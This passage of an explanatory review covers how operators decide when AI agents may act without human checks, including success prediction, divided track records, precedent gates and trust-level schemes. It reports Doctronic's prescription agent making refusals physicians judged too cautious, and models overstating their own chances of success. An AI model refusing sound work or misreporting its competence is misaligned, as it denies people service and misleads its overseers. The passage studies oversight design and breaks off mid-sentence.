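This lets an operator estimate how an agent will do after a change of scaffold, provided that other agents have already used the model and the new scaffold. For new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.93, against 0.85 for a baseline that gave every agent the same chance of success on a given task. The method doesn't work for a model that nobody has tested, and Ge and colleagues warn that the effects of model and scaffold may become less additive as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

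A new model needs new trials, but perhaps only a few. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, estimated agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified from a few tasks each, after removing every agent of the same model family from the comparison data. With 20 random tasks, the plain success rate was off by 8.2 percentage points on average, while an IRT estimate was off by 4.8. Choosing the most informative tasks cut the IRT error to 3.4 points. One random task was barely useful by itself, with an error of 12.7 points, but combining that estimate with one based on comparing the agent's log with other agents' logs reduced the error to 8.1.

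Predictions made without any trials are less dependable. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's success rate from models that favoured similar actions. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.88 in the simulated household where the researchers had compared the actions, but 0.28 on a set of web tasks, where model size alone gave 0.64.

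These methods all estimate an agent's average score on a benchmark. A company that replaced its model could use them to check that routine performance had not dropped sharply, but it would still have to assess the refund task separately.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single ability score describes an agent only crudely if it is good at arithmetic and poor at spotting lies. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates the demands of a task on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people know and want. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) could meet the demand at a given level, so about one in 100 could meet it at level 3.

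GPT-4o, a language model, assigns the levels for each question using written descriptions and examples. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and called the result ADeLe, for *annotated demand levels*. They then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

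Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same work, give an example with four scales. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so a single scale based on these averages would predict success. But the model will probably fail, because on the second scale the question's demand is 4 and the model's ability is 2.

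Real benchmarks show the same thing. One mid-sized reasoning model scored 61.8% on the easier half of a mathematics olympiad benchmark and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. A single difficulty scale would rate the two nearly equal. According to the demand ratings, GPQA requires less reasoning and far more scientific knowledge, so access to a good reference library might help an agent a lot on GPQA but not at all on the olympiad.

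Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 15 models to predict its chance of success from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this method with two others that used the text of the question. One used averaged GloVe vectors, an old and simple kind of word embedding, and the other used a language model with eight billion parameters, trained for the purpose. Each program predicts for only one model, so strong and weak models aren't mixed together as they were in Ge and colleagues' figures. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

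| AUROC for predicting success | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, all three methods work, much as nearest neighbours did in Torti and colleagues' routing tests. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings fell below chance, scoring 0.40 for GPT-4o compared with 0.83 for demand levels. This is the best evidence so far that describing what a task requires carries over to new work better than describing what it looks like. A modern embedding might have done better than GloVe, but the trained language model, a much stronger baseline, also had a larger drop in score than the demand levels did.

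A gate that compares an expected loss with the price of a check needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that among tasks with a predicted success rate of 90%, the agent succeeds on about 90%. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A 4-point error is larger than the 2.5% failure rate that the invoice gate allows, though it is small for most purposes.

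The demand levels were also less informative about strong models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail, and the shortage will have grown as models have improved. Their collection also contains few tasks in which a model must act and then respond to the results, although one scale, *volume*, accounts for how small error rates accumulate over a long task. Ten simple sums in one question rate higher on this scale than a single sum, though they require no more mathematical skill.

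### Asking the agent

The agent might be able to predict which tasks are too hard for it. An operator can ask it for a probability of success before work begins, which takes almost no compute and requires no results from other agents.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for such forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks and had them attempt each task separately. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

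Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract and made money. Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own forecasts, so the weak point was the forecasts. Similarly, a payment agent that wrongly believes it has a 99.99% chance of handling a refund correctly would be acting sensibly, given that belief, if it paid.

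Longer tasks are a harder test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before estimating, it could read the project's files but not run or change anything. The table compares the Brier score of these forecasts (their mean squared error, so lower is better) with the score from forecasting the model's actual average success rate every time.

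| Model | Actual success | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Using the average success rate as the forecast for every task would have given more accurate probabilities than any of the three models did. However, a constant forecast can't rank tasks, and two of the models could do so slightly. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty in that result is wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex).

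A record that includes failures can correct the overconfidence. If tasks with a forecast of 70% succeed 35% of the time, the operator can read "70%" as "35%". This correction doesn't change how the tasks are ranked, so a gate would still escalate the wrong ones. Getting a forecast from a second model wouldn't have helped much either. All three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

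Kaddour and colleagues found slightly lower AUROCs, between 0.51 and 0.58, when agents predicted success after seeing the finished work than when they predicted it earlier, though the differences could be chance. They suspect that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewing agent gave the completed patch 82%, but the patch failed.

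The most recent test, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), compared GLM-5.2, a leading openly available model, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. Each model forecast its success on 189 command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, then attempted every task 32 times. GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 percentage points too high on one benchmark and 15 on the other, while the small models' forecasts were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Evidently the task looked manageable from its description, and the smaller model did not account for its own limits.

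Training may improve an agent's ability to predict its own failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for stating confidence that matches the eventual outcome. In a simulated household described in text, the trained agent could tell earlier in its work which tasks it would fail, and it completed as many as before. It didn't learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, but a gate mostly requires predicting which tasks will fail. The evidence comes from small models in two simple text worlds, and a trial on a shopping site was inconclusive. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) instead estimates an agent's chance of success from the model's internal states, using database and programming tasks.

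### Easy tasks with a trap

Under simple IRT, an agent with higher ability has a better chance on every task. Singh and colleagues found results that contradict this when they altered command-line tasks by breaking a hidden assumption while leaving the instruction unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but lost to it on the altered ones, 61.9% to 74.3%. A single ability scale can't explain this reversal except as chance, whatever difficulties one assigns to the altered tasks.

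A common extension, which Johnson and Helm use, gives each task a second number for how strongly success depends on ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak agents do about equally well. If it is negative, stronger agents do worse. A forged refund request could have a negative *a*, because a weak agent might get stuck on the change-of-details form and ask a clerk for help, while a stronger one completes the form and sends the money. But an operator can learn *a* only from agents that have already attempted the task or others like it, so the extension is better at describing traps afterwards than at predicting them.

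Rating tasks on more scales helps only if one of the scales measures the feature that causes the failure. The instruction to refund a supplier to a new account requires little arithmetic, logic or specialist knowledge, so a rater would probably place it close to a routine invoice on most of ADeLe's 18 scales. The scale for understanding other people's intentions should separate the two if the rater considers whether the sender might be lying. Even then, a forged request would get the same ratings as a genuine one with the same wording. Some failures also don't come from a lack of ability, since an agent may be able to check an account number but habitually skip the check. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore treats a model's tendencies as something to measure alongside its abilities.

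Written scales do have a practical advantage over embeddings here, because a company can add a new one. It could rate every task by how much success depends on confirming something outside the documents, such as who owns a bank account. Routine invoices paid to known accounts would score near zero and the refund would score high, even if their wording were similar. The company would then know that the agent's 300 successes all lie at the bottom of the scale. To find out where the agent starts to fail, the company would need to test it on higher-scoring tasks, for example by planting forged requests in a test copy of the payment system.

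## How finely should a record be divided into kinds of task?

The simplest working method, which needs no embeddings, detectors or difficulty ratings, is to sort tasks into kinds, count the agent's successes and failures on each kind, and let it act alone only on kinds where its record is good enough. Suppose the payment company treats payments to accounts on file and payments to new accounts as different kinds. The agent then has 300 successes with accounts on file and no record with new ones, so the gate escalates the refund.

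Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this method for agents that write and run software. Restarting a service is usually easy to undo, but replacing its passwords and keys can lock out the people who would have to fix a mistake. Jarmak therefore gives an agent no credit for restarting services without problems when judging whether it may replace passwords and keys.

A combined count can also hide a change in reliability on one kind of task. Suppose an agent does 900 restarts and 100 database changes each quarter. In one quarter it fails on 18 restarts and 2 database changes, and in the next it fails on 9 restarts and 11 database changes. Its overall failure rate is 2% in both quarters, but its failure rate on database changes has risen from 2% to 11%.

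Operators can define kinds of task by the size of an action as well as its type. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent may qualify to trade small amounts of a few easily sold securities without permission to borrow, trade derivatives or transfer funds. The paper also doesn't treat good market analysis as evidence that an agent can safely place trades. Similarly, the payment company could treat preparing a refund and releasing one as separate kinds, and separate refunds under $100 from larger ones.

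### Fewer cases in each kind

Every division leaves fewer cases in each kind. If the company treats its 300 clean invoices as one kind, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. If it splits them evenly into ten kinds, each has 30 invoices and a limit of 9.5%. With 30 kinds of ten invoices, the limit for each is 25.9%, although the agent's work is the same in all three cases. Further division ends in the reference-class problem, where each kind contains one task.

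Dividing a record is worthwhile when failure rates differ between kinds of task, as in the earlier example of clean PDFs and phone photographs. Sorting invoices by the first letter of the supplier's name would also leave less data for each kind, but would probably reveal nothing. A record without failures can't show which divisions matter, so the payment company has to reason about what could go wrong. An invoice with a new bank account could fail for a reason that never arose with the routine invoices, so the company has good reason to put such invoices in a separate category.

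Small counts also make percentages unreliable. Jarmak compares nine approvals in ten with 90 in 100. Both are 90%, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 60% in the first case and 83% in the second. If an action rarely causes serious failures, the company may never see enough cases to rule them out. Jarmak concludes that an agent can't earn more autonomy for such an action from its local record, even when every outcome has been clean. Jarmak also traces one suggested standard for promotion, that people approve 95% of an agent's proposals unchanged, to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it.

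A record can also overstate an agent's reliability because of what the operator counts. A reviewer might approve every database query, but only after correcting which customer's data it reads. The approval rate would be 100%, even though the agent would keep making the same mistake if it acted alone. Leaving out proposals that people rejected or abandoned also makes the agent look more reliable, because mostly successes remain.

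### Borrowing from other kinds

Suppose the payment agent has now handled three refunds under supervision and got all three right. A common way to put limits on a success rate is the *Wilson interval*. For a perfect record of n cases, its lower 95% limit is:

n / (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% limits. For three refunds, the lower limit is 3 / 6.84, or 44%.

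The company could instead treat some of the agent's other work as if it had been refunds, which statisticians call *pooling*. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of its other tasks, and the company decides this experience should count as 20 refunds. That adds 19 successes and one failure to the three real refunds, which all succeeded, making 22 successes and one failure. In a standard Bayesian calculation, the chance that the true success rate is below p is then p^22. Setting this to 2.5% gives a lower limit of about 85%.

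The company saw the same three refunds in both cases. The gap between 44% and 85% comes entirely from assuming that the other tasks are similar enough to count as 20 refunds. The change of formula doesn't explain the gap, because the Bayesian calculation gives only 40% when it borrows no tasks and starts with every success rate equally likely. The borrowed tasks alone would have given a limit of 82% before the agent attempted any refunds.

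Pooling also makes the estimate respond more slowly to failures. If the agent had got one of the three refunds wrong, the lower limit would be 21% from the separate record but still 77% from the pooled one.

A company with records of many kinds of work can estimate the weight instead of guessing it. A weight of 20 is appropriate if success rates vary between kinds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around the 95% average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the appropriate weight is about 4. But the payment company has only one well-recorded kind, so it can't measure this variation. It would also have to assume that refunds are a typical kind of work, which is doubtful because thieves target them.

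Keeping the records separate also assumes something about similarity, because it gives the other tasks a weight of zero. That weight is probably too low, since refunds and invoices share a payment system and some of its faults. For a $40,000 refund, though, the company would lose far more by giving the invoices too much weight than by giving them too little.

### How quickly precedents run out

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, tested whether a company's log of millions of steps has enough cases for any reasonable set of kinds. They used a multinational company's purchasing log, which follows orders from request to payment. It contains 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as receiving goods, recording an invoice or removing a payment block.

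They describe each point in a case as a *state* and treat the next recorded event as the decision made there. *Blind mass* is the share of decisions that have too few precedents, where a precedent is an occurrence of the same next step in the same state:

blind mass = total share of decisions for which N(state, next step) < τ

N is the number of precedents in the log for a given combination of state and next step, and τ is the minimum the operator requires. The blind mass is the share of logged decisions whose combination has fewer than τ precedents. For example, if 50 of 10,000 logged decisions are payments made after a change of bank details, and every other combination has at least 100 precedents, the blind mass at τ = 100 is 0.5%.

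Pal and Bhattacharya calculated blind mass using three descriptions of the state. The first included only the latest activity. The second added the type of item and whether the company checks the invoice against a record of goods received. The third also included the order's value, in bands, and whether a person or a program had acted.

| Description of the state | States | Combinations of state and next step | Decisions with under 200 precedents | Decisions with under 1,000 precedents |
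|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| With item type and goods check | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| With order value and person or program | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

At a threshold of 1,000 precedents, refining the description from 42 to 668 states raised the blind mass from about 3% to 13%. The most detailed description still uses only five facts about each step, and it leaves out whether the supplier's bank account has changed. Counting precedents for the state alone, without the next step, would have given a blind mass of 4.6% instead of 12.5%. A company can therefore have seen a situation many times and still have few examples of a particular decision in it.

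The threshold should depend on how low a failure rate the operator needs to show. A thousand precedents without an error would support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and 200 would support 1.5%. The invoice gate allows a failure rate of 2.5%. About 120 precedents would be enough to show that, so the column for 200 is more relevant.

Blind mass limits how much we can conclude from a good average. If an agent is right on 99% of well-supported decisions and the other 12.5% of decisions are blind, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and the log contains too little evidence about the blind decisions to narrow that range much.

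Blind mass misses decisions that never occur in the log, because Pal and Bhattacharya estimate each decision's share from the same log that supplies the precedents. Such a decision has an estimated share of zero and adds nothing to the total. The payment company could find a blind mass of zero in its invoice record and still have no precedent for a refund. The precedents in the purchasing log also come from employees and existing software, so they show which decisions the company makes often, but not whether a new agent makes them well.

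### A gate based on precedents

Pal and Bhattacharya used the same log to build a gate, which escalates a step if any of three conditions holds.

One condition is low *support*, meaning too few recorded visits to the state. The minimum in the paper's main test was 50 visits. This condition counts precedents for the state, not for the decision, although the paper's audit had found far more decisions without precedents than states without them.

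Another is high *entropy*, which measures how much the next step varies:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of visits to the state that led to a given next step. If the same step always follows, the entropy is zero. Two equally common next steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Entropy can be high even when a state has many precedents. The state after a change of approval on one class of high-value order has 1,379 precedents in the log, which a plain count would treat as good coverage, but its entropy is 3.07 bits, about the same as for eight equally likely next steps.

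The remaining condition is high *value at risk*. A state's score is the logarithm of the average amount of money involved in it, divided by the largest such logarithm for any state, so it runs from 0 to 1. Pal and Bhattacharya escalated states above 0.6. Because the scale is logarithmic, this cut-off includes states whose averages are far below the largest. If the largest average were $1 million, the gate would escalate any state with an average above about $4,000.

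The researchers fitted the gate on the first 80% of cases by date and tested it on the last 20% (50,347 cases). Their agent was a simulated rule that chose the most common next step for the current state. A choice counted as correct if it matched the next step in the log.

When the gate allowed up to 2 bits of entropy, 42.3% of the test cases stayed within that limit from start to finish. Only 16.1% of all test cases finished with no escalation or mismatch. So about six in ten of the cases left entirely to the agent contained at least one step that differed from the log.

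A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since a clerk can often record two documents in either order. An AI agent that read the documents might also choose much better than a rule that always takes the most common step. The 16.1% therefore measures how predictable this purchasing process is from five facts, and is a poor estimate of how often a real agent would succeed.

The test shows that a divided record can predict later results in the same process. The share of precedents that followed the most common next step served as a forecast of how often the simulated agent would match the log. Across the range of entropy limits, the forecast was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points. At a limit of 2 bits, the forecast was 67.5% and the actual rate was 63.7%. An error of that size would matter a great deal for a gate that allows at most 2.5% failures.

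Making the gate stricter by lowering the entropy limit from 2 bits to 1.5 raised the match rate on steps the agent handled alone only modestly, from 63.7% to 68.4%, and increased the average number of human interventions per case from 2.26 to 3.02.

It also left almost no cases wholly to the agent. On the full log, 72.2% of steps passed the 2-bit gate, but only 49.6% of cases passed at every step. With the limit at 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps passed, but only 7.1% of cases passed at every step. Many cases go through the same few states, such as creating an order or recording an invoice, so escalating those states interrupts most of the work. An operator who divides a record by step therefore also needs to check coverage for whole tasks.

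### Rules for separate records

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), one of several proposals for turning separate records into permissions, gives each of an agent's skills its own trust level. At the lowest of the four levels, the agent only drafts actions. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, a person checks a sample of completed actions, and at the fourth, the agent acts freely and people audit the results later. A sales agent could have full freedom to assess potential customers but only be allowed to draft contract negotiations. A program may lower a skill's level after a serious decline in results, but only a person may raise it.

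Larsen and Moghaddam keep refunds above a set amount under human control, whatever the agent's record elsewhere. They don't specify how good the results must be before a person raises a level. Their position paper has no outcome data.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a formula for promoting a skill. It divides the skill's outputs into successive batches of equal size and measures the share of each batch that people had to correct. Promotion requires a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than the rate three batches earlier, and a person must authorize it. If an automatic quality score is available, enough of the latest outputs must also pass it.

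Read literally, the formula would never promote the invoice agent, because the agent's correction rate has always been zero and can't be lower than it was three batches ago. The formula could also favor promotion when a reviewer has stopped checking, because it counts uncorrected mistakes as successes. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They report a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model scored another's answers. It measured the quality of advice and did not test whether promoted skills stayed reliable.

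A stricter approach is to forbid any transfer between areas of work. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents software that decides which fact to keep when agents write contradictory ones to a shared memory. The software gives each agent a separate trust score in each domain. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts in medicine at a neutral 0.5, whatever its overall average. This is partly to stop a compromised agent from building a reputation on easy work and using it in a more valuable domain.

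The scores also move halfway back to 0.5 after 30 days without new outcomes, so a score of 0.95 becomes 0.725. That seems sensible for an agent whose surroundings keep changing, though it would also penalize an agent that is good at a kind of task it rarely gets.

Jlassi and colleagues report outcome data for memory conflicts, but not for permissions. On a synthetic benchmark, their full method chose a wrong fact when the right one was available in 12.7% of the conflicts it decided. The figure was 15.5% with every trust score fixed at 0.5, and 23.3% with a rule that always kept the latest fact. The full method also decided 57.7% of conflicts, compared with 32.6% when trust was fixed. Records of past reliability evidently helped, but they didn't compare separate scores for each domain with pooled scores, so their results can't show whether separating the domains helped.

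*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, starts every new type of task as "Unproven", regardless of the AI system's general ability. It recommends at least three review cycles before the first promotion, five before the next and eight before the last. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without approval.

Counting cycles doesn't measure how many tasks the agent has done. If each cycle contained one refund, three clean cycles would be the same three-for-three record as before, with a lower limit of 44%. Bara also bars AI from an unproven type of task when an error would be serious, so the payment agent could never gain a record on $40,000 refunds through the ordinary process. It could practise on small refunds, but the company would have to decide whether small and large refunds are the same kind of task. Bara describes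 the thresholds as reasoned estimates and leaves testing them in real teams to future work.

Other proposals also treat kinds of task separately, but they don't settle how much evidence is enough. *Soei* (2026) would grant coding agents a level of autonomy for each class of task and withdraw it automatically when results got worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would replace a single reputation score with separate credentials for specific skills or domains. By contrast, *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each agent a single trust score.

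### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah provides outcome data from real work. The state allowed Doctronic to test an AI agent that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Physicians review all of the agent's early decisions, then only a sample in later phases.

Published accounts differ on how the record is divided. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits for workers' compensation, describe a review of the first 250 patients in total.

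With a total of 250 across all categories, a category that made up 2% of renewals would have about five reviewed cases, assuming one renewal per patient. Even if all 250 were correct, those five wouldn't rule out a 45% failure rate in that category. With 250 for each category, a perfect result would rule out any failure rate above about 1.2%, but ten categories would require 2,500 reviews.

Utah took a narrower approach with a second company, Legion, whose agent may renew only certain psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the requests are independent, an agent could narrowly pass the first stage with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%, and the second with a rate of 1.6%. These rates are still averages over every drug the agent handles.

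Doctronic's results so far would fall short of that standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a second physician's opinion was also counted, at least one of the two supported the renewal in 97% of cases. So some of the other 9% were disagreements between doctors, which could keep even a very good agent below 98%. The physicians also judged 31% of the agent's refusals too cautious.

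The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months of the pilot. But physicians were still involved in every renewal seven months in, so the absence of reports can't show how the agent would do without them. The published agreement rates also combine all the drugs.

Doctronic's founders hope to extend the agent to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if it proves safe. For a renewal, a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug, but for a new prescription, the agent must make that decision. Dividing the renewal record by drug would make it more informative about renewals, but it would still contain no cases of the agent deciding whether a patient needs a drug.

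## Can a system learn its own competence and pass on the work it would fail?

The rules for each Utah pilot set in advance how many renewals physicians must review. An agent could instead adjust how much supervision it gets by learning how people respond to its work. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a design for robots and self-driving vehicles.

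### Learning from approvals and overrides

The *competence-aware system* in the experiments has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the next, *verified* autonomy, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Under *supervised* autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can take over, and under *unsupervised* autonomy, it acts alone. An *autonomy profile* sets the permitted levels for each action in each situation. A payment agent's profile might let it pay a routine invoice unsupervised but permit only the two lowest levels for a refund to a new account.

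The system learns from the person's responses. At the verified level the person approves or refuses, and at the supervised level the person overrides the system or lets it continue. The system estimates how likely each response is for every combination of situation, action and level. It then plans how to finish the task with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for the person's help, using only permitted levels.

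Suppose a clerk's check of a proposed refund costs $5, and processing a refund by hand costs $12. If the clerk approves 90% of the agent's proposals and processes the rest by hand, asking for approval costs an average of $5 + 0.1 × $12 = $6.20 per refund, so the agent should ask. If the clerk approves only 20%, the average rises to $14.60, which is more than the $12 for processing by hand, so the agent should hand over the refund immediately. Basich and colleagues define the system's *competence* for an action as the cheapest level of autonomy, given how the person would respond.

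The system can't estimate responses at a level it has never used, so it sometimes has to try a new one. Under *gated exploration*, it considers only the levels next to its current one, favours those it expects to be more efficient, and asks a person before using any level that the profile forbids. For example, if a clerk has regularly approved an agent's refunds, the agent could ask to issue them under supervision, and the clerk could refuse.

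### What the convergence result promises

Basich and colleagues prove that such a system will eventually use the best level in every situation, whatever it first guesses about the person's responses. The proof assumes that the person almost always responds the same way to the same situation, and that every combination of situation and action keeps coming up. The person must also be willing to permit each level between the starting level and the best one. The person can change their mind early on without lasting harm if their responses eventually settle, but the researchers expect the responses to settle only while the system's abilities stay fixed. After an update to the agent's model, the system could have to start learning again.

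The system also learns what the person will allow, which may differ from what it can safely do. If a clerk regularly approved forged refunds, an agent could predict the clerk's approvals perfectly and ask to issue those refunds unsupervised. Unsupervised actions produce no feedback in the four-level design, so the agent wouldn't learn from the losses that followed.

Basich and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one domain, a robot delivered packages on a university campus and at first needed a person's approval or manual help at every road crossing and door. Door colours indicated which doors it could open, but their meaning varied between buildings, so the robot had to learn it from the person's responses. When it repeated a single delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it had stopped asking, did 87.5% of its actions alone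 and left the rest to the person. By then it had received about 275 responses and used the optimal level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still reach.

The robot used the most efficient level in only about 90% of situations across the whole campus, including places it no longer visited. When random deliveries kept taking it to different places, it reached nearly 100% across the campus, but needed about 450 episodes and 375 responses to do so. These percentages measure how well the robot adapted to the person's responses, so a system could score 100% even if the person approved dangerous actions.

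In the other domain, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. After fewer than 60 responses from the person, it used the most efficient level in almost 90% of situations. Because mistakes here could be serious, the researchers limited how widely each approval applied. Approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away changed the estimate for other single-lane roads, but not for any other distance. The researchers therefore chose which situations were similar enough to share evidence, and the car learned only how the person responded within each group.

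### When situations only look alike

Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model of the world doesn't distinguish between them. A person who approves the push doors and refuses the pull doors will appear to respond at random. The original system would probably settle on low autonomy for every door, which is safe but wasteful.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use apparent randomness in a person's responses to find features missing from the system's model. Their method looks for a situation that has occurred at least 30 times but in which the system still can't confidently predict the person's response. It then searches the features that the sensors record but the model doesn't use, and picks the one that correlates most strongly with the person's responses. It retrains the prediction model with that feature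 on three-quarters of the responses and tests it on the rest. The method keeps the feature if predictions improve by a set amount and no previously predictable situation becomes unpredictable.

For example, a clerk might have approved 20 of 40 proposed refunds. If all 20 approvals were for accounts on file and all 20 refusals were for new accounts, adding whether the account is on file to the description would make all the clerk's decisions predictable. The agent could then earn more autonomy for refunds to accounts on file without gaining any for refunds to new accounts.

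The researchers tested this on a similar campus. The robot started with only two features, the traffic at a crossing and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crossing, the size of the door and whether it pushed or pulled. Other features were decoys, such as door colour, which matched door size in one building. With random deliveries, the system found the features that mattered, ignored the decoys and came to use the most efficient level almost everywhere. The original system improved by only a few percentage points.

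When the robot repeated a single delivery, it never found that visibility was the missing feature for crossings, because it used only one crossing and its feedback didn't vary enough. The invoice agent has the same problem. All 300 of its payments went to accounts on file, so even if a clerk had approved every one, there would have been no inconsistency to investigate. The method can separate two kinds of task only after a person has treated them differently, and only if the system records whatever led the person to do so. If the clerk decides by phoning the supplier and nobody logs the call, no recorded feature will explain the decisions.

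### Choosing the best agent or deciding whether any may act

*Learning to defer* is a related approach in which developers train a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to an expert, using cases with known answers. They score the pair on their combined errors. Ideally, the rule passes on a case when:

P(classifier is wrong) > P(expert is wrong) + cost of asking

The penalty for asking the expert is measured in errors, so at a penalty of 0.05, asking 20 times is as bad as making one error.

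This rule compares the classifier with the expert but doesn't require either to be accurate. Suppose an agent would mishandle 30% of a certain kind of refund, and a clerk would mishandle 40% because the forgeries are convincing. The rule leaves those refunds with the agent. But the earlier gate allowed a failure rate of only 2.5% when a mistake cost $200, so neither should pay without a further check, such as a call to the supplier.

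Routers compare language models in a similar way. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. A *cascade* tries a weaker model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer fails a quality check. Most other routers choose a model based on the text of the request, before any model answers. The paper studied three pools of models and found that, depending on the pool, 8% to 14% of the questions were failed by every model in it. On those questions, a router that must choose a model can only choose one that will fail.

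A gate therefore needs the option of letting no model act. If three models have a 60%, 45% and 30% chance of handling a refund correctly, a router that only compares those chances picks the first model, while a gate that requires at least a 97.5% chance escalates the refund.

### BoundaryRouter on familiar and new questions

*Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests *BoundaryRouter*, which chooses between a single answer from a language model and a slower agent that can use tools. It is meant for operators who don't yet have any correct answers. The operator runs both systems on a small set of questions and stores each question with the two answers and the time each took. For a new question, BoundaryRouter uses shared words and embeddings to retrieve the records of the most similar stored questions. A language model then reads these records and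 chooses between the two systems, following written rules for weighing likely quality against speed.

The researchers built a benchmark, *RouteBench*, from 30 open-ended tasks in the GAIA collection and 57 academic questions in the MMLU collection. The familiar set contains the stored questions, a second contains reworded versions of them, and a third, which the paper calls out-of-domain, contains new questions from the same two collections. The score is the average of four F1 values, one for each system on each collection. An F1 of 1 means that the router sent a system every question it should have received and no others.

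With GPT-5 making the choices, BoundaryRouter scored 0.83 on familiar questions, 0.81 on reworded ones and 0.61 on new ones, even though the new questions came from the same collections. It was especially bad at identifying new academic questions that needed the agent, where its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.32.

Similar past questions weren't always helpful, as the scores on the new questions show:

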